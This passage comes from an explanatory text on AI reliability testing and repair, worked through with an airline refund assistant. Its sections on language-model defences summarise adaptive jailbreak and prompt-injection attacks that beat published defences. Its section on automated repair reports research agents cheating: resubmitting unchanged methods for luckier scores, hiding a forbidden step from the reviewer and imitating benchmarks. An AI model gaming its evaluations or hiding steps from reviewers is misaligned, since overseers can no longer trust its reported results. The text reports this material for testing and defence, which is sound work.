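The last relation exposes the fault because the assistant, counting by UTC, still gets seven days. It wouldn't expose the fault on a midday flight from London, so the tester should apply it to departures from every airport at every hour. The first two relations can't reveal the fault because the assistant makes the same mistake before and after the change. They can still reveal requests where word order or date format affects the decision.

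Reordering sentences can change a message's meaning if one begins with "then" or "instead", so a different result may be correct. The date 07/06 could mean 7 June or 6 July, and an assistant that asks which one is meant has behaved well. Violations can also occur by chance. If the assistant has an independent 5% chance of error on every run, two runs of the same message will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The tester should therefore also run pairs of unchanged messages, and look for relations that break more often than those pairs disagree.

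Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests flagged a violation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that the violation rate reached 80% for some relations, but that only about 62% of the 937 violations the team inspected were real faults. In the rest, the change had altered the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. The airline can avoid many false alarms of the second kind by comparing the decision and the sum instead of the wording of the letter.

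Rewording tests, such as those used to compute Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores, use the same principle as adversarial testing. However, they measure the average effect of ordinary variation, while an adversarial tester keeps looking for the worst variant.

### Injecting faults into tools and networks

Some failures begin outside the model, in a tool that crashes or a network that loses a reply. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Testers therefore cause them on purpose. Netflix made this practice, now called chaos engineering, well known with its Simian Army, a set of programs that disrupted the company's live systems.

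The tester places a small program between the system and its tools, and chooses which fault the program causes, when, and for how long. The tester then compares each run with a fault-free run of the same task and checks what changed in the outside world.

The most instructive fault to test for the airline is a lost reply, where the payment system sends the refund but its confirmation never reaches the assistant. If the assistant tries again, the customer may be refunded twice, but if it treats every missing confirmation as a success, it will miss the refunds that failed.

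Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied such interruptions in software that carries out an agent's actions, such as updating a support ticket. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses under ten kinds of fault and kept a separate record of what actually happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler designs repeated the action 117 times. The full design never repeated it, because it kept a durable log and gave each action an identifier that let the receiving system recognise duplicates.

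Blocking duplicates was not enough for recovery. When Xu switched off the step that checks the receiving system for completed actions, no action happened twice, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed an action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. Similarly, a limit of one refund per booking would keep the airline from paying twice, but the assistant would still be unable to tell the customer whether the refund had gone out. The full design also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

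In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with a program that injects faults. To make the mix of faults realistic, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect tools to AI agents, and matched the frequency of each fault to the reports. They then gave 25 tasks to two open models in three agent programs. They ran each combination of task, model and program three times without the injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The average task score, assigned by another model, fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle injector to 3.23 with faults. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

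This was a severe test because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and even a well-built agent may have no way to finish a task if a tool stays broken. The share of permanent faults was probably so high because people seldom report a problem that goes away by itself. Most agents coped well in the Princeton team's much milder fault test.

Iannillo and colleagues also found that no fault had occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain one. In 17 of those, the agent had produced a plausible answer without calling any tool. Excluding all 55 increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%. Testers therefore need to check that each fault occurred, because counting runs without one makes the system look more robust than it is.

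Tan and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the model's replies instead of the tools' replies. Their software, AgentChaos, intercepts replies sent over HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, so the agent's code stays unchanged. It can return an error, delay the reply, empty it, cut it short, garble it or put it in the wrong format. It can apply each of these six faults to the text or the tool call, on any of four schedules, which gives 48 configurations. Another 17 combine faults or place them at particular points. The team drops any run in which the fault did not occur.

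On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the faults cut the success rates of four multi-agent systems running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 18 to 49 percentage points. MapCoder lost the most. It passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so damage to an early reply can spoil every later step.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on both the model and the software around it. MapCoder came last with all four models tested, which supports this conclusion. The full ranking of the systems varied by model, although AgentChaos's project page states that it was identical for every model. In the page's own HumanEval figures, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-5.2 it lost more than every system except MapCoder.

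Faults that left a plausible reply did more harm than obvious ones. An agent can retry after an error message, but it may treat a truncated reply as complete. Truncated replies were the most harmful fault, and methods for diagnosing faults identified them only 4.3% of the time. Similarly, the five agents in *AgentCheck* (2026) passed about 92% of trials in which an injected fault kept a tool from running properly, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. The airline should therefore test with a booking record that is missing a flight as well as with a booking database that is down.

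### Changing images along the gradient

A tester who has a neural network's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error. This set of slopes is the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2014, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

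The changes can be too small to see because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 colour values by a weight of size 0.01 and sums the results. If the tester moves every value by 1/255 of its range, always in the direction that pushes the sum towards the wrong answer, the sum changes by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

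An ordinary camera is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. For a preset scenario without attackers, testers learn more from changes that do occur. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used an image generator to edit pictures from a robot's cameras, for example by changing the background or adding a person. They measured how far the robot's internal representation of each edited picture lay from those of normal pictures, and predicted

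success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged as abnormal

The researchers set the threshold for "abnormal" so that the formula gave the right success rate under normal conditions. They then tested its predictions in more than 500 trials with real robots under twelve altered conditions. The average error was 0.10 for one control program and 0.19 for the other. Raising or lowering the table cut one robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. An average error of 0.19 is too large for a reliability claim, but the method can show which conditions to test first in expensive real-robot trials.

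### Searching simulated traffic

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find the most likely paths to a mid-air collision under a prototype collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. In a related approach, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car. Because most driving is uneventful, they focused the training on safety-critical moments.

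In adaptive stress testing, a learning program disturbs the simulation at every time step and receives a reward. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used these rewards:

- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a
- 0 at the end if the vehicles collide
- −α − c × d at the end if they don't, where d is the smallest gap between them, and α and c are constants

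The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the program scores highest when it uses likely disturbances to cause a collision. The last term gives a near miss a higher score than a wide one, which guides the program before it has caused any collision.

Warner and colleagues tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck by simulating a car cutting in ahead of it and adding noise to the truck's estimate of the car's position. At 50 metres, the noise along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

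| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Diffusion-based sampling trains a model to generate noise, keeps the most dangerous 30% of the results and trains again on those. It found collisions far less often than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and required noise that was much less improbable. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern once it had found it. Its 94.6% figure measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes and is almost no guide to how often the truck would crash on a road. Estimating failure rates from such collisions takes further calculation.

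### Models and people as testers

Red teaming began in the military, where one team played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in a plan. At first, people red-teamed language models by hand, but they can try only a limited number of cases. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. In such a set-up, the target answers each question, a grader scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the scores to write, or learn to write, more effective questions. Without a reward for novelty, the attacking model may keep repeating one successful trick. It may also learn to produce questions whose answers the grader wrongly marks as failures, so people should check a sample of the reported failures.

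AI models can also design tests for drones and robots. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes AI agents that look for flaws in drone autopilots. One agent proposes a flaw and another writes a simulation to test it. In a random sample of 50 proposals, the second agent produced a valid test for 36 on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a model that processes images and text chose where to deform objects so that a robot would fail to grasp them. It caused severe failures in fewer rounds than manual selection did.

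Human testers are still valuable for finding failures that nobody has defined. A refund clerk knows which excuses customers invent, and may notice that a correct refusal omits a voucher the customer is entitled to. The airline could give each tester a role, such as a passenger who claims that a manager approved an exception or one who confuses two bookings. When a tester finds a new kind of failure, a model can write hundreds of variants of the input to show how widely the failure occurs.

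### Judging a find

A tester should first ask whether the failing case can occur in the preset scenario. The refund assistant's scenario has no attachments, so a failure that needs one doesn't count against its reliability claim. If the airline's website does let customers attach files, the tester has found a mistake in the scenario. The tester should also ask whether the system could physically have avoided the failure. Of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found, Warner and colleagues attribute five to the truck's planner and call the other four unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. But the planner might have prevented some of those four by keeping a larger gap earlier.

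The expected answer may also be wrong, as it was for many of the original τ-bench tasks. For a disputed refund, the airline can ask two clerks to apply the fare rules separately, without seeing the assistant's answer.

Ten failures may have one cause. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 collisions by the shape of the noise and found three clusters. They reconstructed a typical noise pattern for each cluster, and replaying these patterns caused collisions again. For the refund assistant, a tester can remove one detail at a time from a failing request until the failure disappears. If ten failures all disappear when the departure moves from evening to noon, they probably share the date fault. To confirm this, an engineer can correct the time conversion in a copy of the system and replay all ten.

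The number of failures found is a poor measure of a search's success. In a random search over ordinary positions, Jiang and colleagues found 943 failures of the surgical robot, and in every one the needle went straight from inside the eye into forbidden tissue. A search over the two angles and the depth found only 624 failures in the same number of tests, but they fell into six patterns, including some failures in which the needle left the eye safely and strayed afterwards. Different faults in the controller can also send the needle the same way, so similar outcomes don't prove a common cause.

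### When a search finds nothing

A search may find nothing because the system is sound or because the search is weak. In the truck study, the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how strongly the searching program reacts to each result. Warner and colleagues tried several rates before the main test. At a rate of 0.0003, 96% of the runs ended in a collision. At 0.001 and at 0.00005, only 3% did. The truck's software was the same throughout, so someone who had tried only a poor setting might have thought it much safer than it was.

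Tests that cover the whole range of inputs can still miss failures. Jiang and colleagues divided the needle's possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and tested one position in each. These tests missed four of the seven failure patterns that their other searches found, because positions within the same cell can lead to different failures.

The most direct way to test a search is to plant known faults and see whether it finds them. Jiang and colleagues did something close to this. They compared a repaired controller with an older version whose known defect appeared only when two motors neared their limits.

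| Search | Failure rate, defective version | Failure rate, repaired version | Tests of the defective version near the motor limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.33% | 3.39% | 775 |
| Guided by earlier failures | 91.26% | 89.49% | 10,698 |

The overall results from random testing did not reveal the defect. The guided search ran about 14 times as many tests in the relevant region, and the defective version did visibly worse. The difference was still under two percentage points because other failures were so common.

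*AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent's "code", where testers can plant faults, includes its prompts, its tools and the order in which its components run. The airline could restore last year's fare rules, remove the limit on retries, or delete a sentence from the assistant's instructions. It could also reintroduce faults it has already repaired. Someone other than the testers should choose the faults and keep the list.

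The results also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain undiscovered. If the testers find 14 of 20 planted faults and seven real ones, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the system had about 7 × 20 / 14 = 10 real faults, so about three remain. This estimate is likely too low, because people tend to plant faults they can imagine, and real faults that have survived earlier tests are probably harder to find. If the testers find none of the 20 planted faults and no real ones, the results are hardly evidence that the system is reliable.

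## Using the failures found to change the system

Once a search has found a failure and an engineer has traced its cause, the airline has to decide how much of the system to change. A larger change may fix more failures at once, but it is more likely to alter behaviour that was already correct.

### From the smallest change to the largest

| Change | What it could mean for the date fault | Main drawback |
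|---|---|---|
| Amend the specification | Send tickets for evening flights from western airports to staff | The assistant serves fewer customers |
| Add a rule or check | Convert departure times to local time in ordinary code | The rule covers only what its author foresaw |
| Retrain on the failures | Train the model on corrected examples of late departures | The model may learn the examples without learning the rule |
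| Train against a search | Have a program look for wrong refunds while the model trains | Training costs more, and the search may miss a kind of failure |

The specification should be amended if its wording caused the failure, for example because it didn't say whose calendar applies. But it is also tempting to amend it just to make a failure disappear. If one ticket in ten is for an evening flight from a western airport, an amendment that sends all of these tickets to staff would use up the airline's whole 10% allowance for referrals.

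A rule is the best repair for the date fault, because a few lines of code give the right day for every airport, including those nobody tested. Retraining suits failures that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as misreading a muddled request. The airline would collect the requests that failed, write the right answer to each, and train the model further on them, mixed with ordinary requests so that the model keeps its other skills. An airline that rents its model may not be able to retrain it, which leaves the first two options and changes to the model's instructions.

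### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Developers can use a fixed collection of known failures, or they can run a new search at every step of training. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formulating the second approach as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

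Here x is an input, y its right answer, f_θ the model with weights θ, and L the error. The solution to the inner part is the change δ that raises the error most without moving any input value by more than ε. The solution to the outer part is the set of weights that minimizes the average of this worst-case error over the training data.

A small classifier shows what the inner part does. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 1.5. If each input can change by up to 0.3, the worst change lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and the score becomes

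2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6

so the answer is still "yes". If each input can change by up to 0.6, the worst score is 2 × 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the answer flips. In general, the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 3ε here. The answer is therefore safe as long as ε is below 0.5.

The outer part would favour a classifier such as 2x₁ − 0.5. It also gives this input a score of 1.5, but because it has only one weight, a change of 0.6 lowers the score only to 0.3. However, it ignores x₂, so it will make mistakes on ordinary inputs that can be told apart only by x₂.

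In a large neural network nobody can write down the worst change, so training has to search for it:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. In the inner loop, change each example in small steps along the gradient to raise the error, and pull any value that has moved further than ε back to the limit.
3. In the outer loop, adjust the model's weights once to reduce the error on the changed examples.
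4. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh because the model's weak points have moved.

If the inner loop takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights needs about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

### What robustness costs on images

Researchers have measured the effect on accuracy most thoroughly for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models. The comparison uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods.

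| Images and permitted change | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost compared with a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

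For about half of the models, Bunzel had to estimate the loss from an ordinary model of a related design, so the last column is approximate.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model for changes of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images, so it makes five mistakes per 1,000, compared with 64 for the robust model. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust model is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. In a preset scenario without attackers, the ordinary model is the better choice for a buyer who cares only about accuracy.

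### A majority vote over noisy copies

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger search won't find a harmful change. Randomized smoothing does offer one, for a limited kind of change. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Written as a formula, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the answer c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c)

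where each value of the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the majority. If a share p of noisy copies gets the leading answer, and p is above one half, the answer is safe within

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The least favourable classifier with this p has a flat boundary that many standard deviations from the image, so the image can move that far before half of its noisy copies land on the other side. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is about 0.5. If p rises to 97.7%, the radius doubles to about 1.

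The system estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose σ is 0.5 and every copy in the sample gets the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies give a certified radius of 0.75, and 1,000 copies give 1.23. Each classification therefore requires hundreds or thousands of runs.

Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. The radius limits the total length of the change, so it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny one to all of them. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input moves each value by only a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rotating the photograph slightly usually changes it by much more. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022),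 the ordinary method certifies only a ball around the input, although researchers have extended it to regions of other shapes.

The certificate also doesn't establish that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) even rates an altered image as a stronger attack if the certified radius around its wrong answer is larger. Such a certificate would be little use for the refund assistant, because the assistant's date fault produces the wrong refund even when the input is unchanged.

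### Retraining a Go program

Programs that far outplay people can still have exploitable weaknesses, even in the board game Go, where exact rules and a limited number of moves seem to make robustness easy to achieve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attacking program that won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo still evaluates it as safe. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

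KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired program and tried two defences of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a type better suited to relating distant parts of the board. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defender looks ahead before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The 27% in the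 first row comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| Stored positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Stored positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
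| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, usually with relatively little computing power. The "gift" attacker needed 6% as much as KataGo's training, and the fresh attacker needed under 5% as much as the nine-round defence. But the defences made the ring attack harder. The fresh attacker almost never won once the defender made 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo at that setting.

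Each new version of the defender in the nine-round experiment quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why the collection would have to be very large. Rings vary in size, in the empty points they contain and in the stones around them, in far too many combinations to list. Rings seldom occur when KataGo plays itself, so it learns little about them in ordinary training, and what it learns about one ring doesn't carry over well to others.

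The same project page mentions another weakness, in deciding when to pass, which the researchers patched by hand. The date fault is more like that weakness than like the ring, because someone can write down the whole rule for converting time zones.

A later network design has done better against the original attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two types of network that Tseng and colleagues had tested separately. Over 720 games that began with a ring on the board, the new design lost 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a conventional one. But they didn't train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's repaired versions had also done well against the original attacker, losing only when someone trained a new one.

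### Defences for language models

Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or a note in a booking. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but those evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks or searches that took no account of the defence.

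Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their automated searches to each defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

- Two defences added warnings or reminders to the model's instructions. On the fixed tests as few as 1% of attacks succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Three defences trained the model on attacks. One of them had allowed 2% of attacks on the fixed test and allowed 96% under the adaptive search. Another failed every time.
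- Four defences used a separate filter to detect attacks. The search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- One defence ran the model a second time with a different task to see whether it took the same suspicious actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attackers knew how the defence worked.

On a selection of these cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case. This comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

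These attackers had large computing budgets and could see the filters' confidence scores, so the results don't predict how often ordinary customers would get past a defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results do show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is hardly evidence that a defence will stop a customer who keeps trying. The airline can expect some customers to keep trying because its assistant pays out money, so it should rely on the €500 limit inside the payment system rather than on a trained refusal.

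Nasr and colleagues conclude from research on images that adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if the search for attacks runs during training, and only against the kinds of attack it covers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies this idea to language models by training an attacking model and a defending model together. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against the defending model more often than fixed ones, but less often than they did against the other defences tested. The advantage over those defences was greatest for attacks written in readable text, which the training mainly targeted.

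### Automated repair of ten failures

The most encouraging evidence on retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to repair ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks, claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already introduced an agent for similar repairs.

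For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the repair had closed:

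share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The shares closed on each benchmark were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. If a repair closes half the gap on two benchmarks but does nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so a repair had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. Methods were also rejected if they clearly lowered the model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

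Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the scores for all ten failures. On deception they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. Progress was uneven, and in a comparison of set-ups for repairing sycophancy, none closed more than 30% of the gap. The human baseline came from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to test and improve it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

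For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated multi-turn conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The repair didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so the variety of the tests seems to have mattered.

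A good score still didn't guarantee a good result elsewhere. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more original methods. These scored at least as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audits the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. An agent can only work on a failure that someone knows how to measure, which rules out many of the rare or new failures that a reliability engineer most wants to remove.

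### How repairs go wrong

A model trained on the failures found in testing may memorise the correct answers. Suppose testers find 40 messages that make the refund assistant fail, and the airline trains the model on them. If the model then passes all 40, this is weak evidence that the airline has fixed the underlying problem. The airline should test new messages that could fail for the same reason but have different dates, airports and wording.

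A repair can also cause new failures. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a version of the program that trained for months on a small board and became worse at judging positions on the full-sized one. Similarly, suppose 50 customers a month falsely claim that a manager approved a refund, and the refund assistant accepts 40 of the claims. Retraining stops all 40 wrong refunds, but it also makes the assistant refuse 15% of the 400 customers who have a genuine approval, which adds 60 wrong refusals. Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent worked on all ten failures together, and they rejected any repair that significantly worsened one of them or made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

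Finally, a test set loses its independence as engineers use it to choose between repairs. Suppose the airline tries 20 versions of its assistant on the same 500 requests, and each version has a 3% chance of error on each request. An average version makes 15 mistakes, but the best of the 20 will typically make about eight. The airline would choose that version and report 98.4% accuracy, although the version is no better than the others and would average 97% on new requests.

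Some of the repair agents exploited this effect. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agents hid a forbidden step from the reviewer or wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. Engineers who rerun a failed test until it passes introduce the same bias as the resubmissions, even if they don't intend to cheat.

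### Regression suites and held-out failures

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers run after every change to check whether the change broke anything. The airline's suite should include several variants of each repaired failure, along with a sample of ordinary requests that the assistant handles correctly. The airline should compare the results request by request, because a repair that fixes 20 requests and breaks 15 still raises the total number handled correctly.

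Random errors complicate the comparison. If a suite has 300 tests and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time, at least one test will fail in 95% of runs even when nothing has changed. The airline can rerun each failed test, say, 20 times on both the old and new versions, and block the change if the new version fails clearly more often. It should decide beforehand how large a difference will block the change, so that nobody can keep rerunning tests until the new version passes.

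Engineers see the regression suite constantly, so they also need to test the system on failures they haven't seen. Setting aside a whole type of failure is a better test than setting aside a random fifth of the known failures, many of which will be near copies of those used in the repair. The airline might have four types, which are mistakes at date boundaries, false claims of approval, confusion between two bookings, and damaged replies from tools. It could retrain the model on three types and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with a different type held out. If the assistant improves only on the types it was trained on, the airline should expect it to fail on the next new type.

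Someone outside the repair team should keep the held-out cases and limit how often the team can test against them. Chen and colleagues never mentioned the held-out benchmark to their agents, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data. However, the researchers chose the methods with the best held-out scores for further testing. They therefore treated the Petri audits, which they had not used to select anything, as the final test.

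The airline also needs testers who know exactly what it changed and try to get around it, as the retrained Go attackers did. Engineers can use any failure the testers find to make the next repair. After that, the failure belongs in the regression suite, and the testers have to find new cases to hold out.

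## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose the repaired refund assistant handles 300 fresh test requests without a serious failure. The airline can rule out only failure rates high enough to make this result unlikely. It can't conclude that the assistant never fails, because an assistant that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass all 300 about three times in four.

### The rule of three

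If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most one in 20 such sets of tests would come out clean. The probability that this assistant's rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the airline had reason to believe beforehand.

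The airline wants at least 99.5% of requests to be free of serious and critical failures, so it needs 600 tests with no such failures. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the airline needs 950 tests in total. If two fail, the bound is 6.3/n and the airline needs 1,260.

Requiring a perfect score takes fewer tests but often rejects reliable assistants. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the allowed maximum, would still fail at least one of 600 tests 45% of the time. If the airline runs 1,260 tests and allows two failures, it will reject that assistant only about 13% of the time. The airline has to choose the number of allowed failures before it sees the results.

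When engineers repair a system, they have to restart the count of failure-free operating time. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

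### What the safety targets demand

Rabanser and colleagues' survey of safety-critical industries gives two numerical targets, one for aviation and one for SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. The table applies the rule of three to both, as well as to the refund assistant and a target for self-driving cars that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

| Target | Unit | Failure-free testing needed |
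|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant: serious or critical failures below 0.5% | Per request | 600 requests |
| SIL 4: dangerous failures below 10⁻⁵ | Not stated, probably per demand | 300,000 demands |
| Self-driving car: one death per billion miles | Per mile | 3 billion miles |
| Airliner: one catastrophic failure per billion hours | Per flight hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The amount of testing needed depends on the missing unit. IEC 61508 rates equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, by failures per demand, and equipment that acts continuously by failures per hour. If 10⁻⁵ were an hourly rate, the test would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

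Aviation needs a strict target because aircraft fly so many hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. For cars, the baseline is American drivers, who have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. One death per billion miles would be about ten times better, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand an improvement of 100 or 1,000 times.

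### Why testing alone cannot reach them

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program can learn from watching it run without failure. Under their model of complete ignorance, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 1% chance of running another 100,000. To claim a 50% chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

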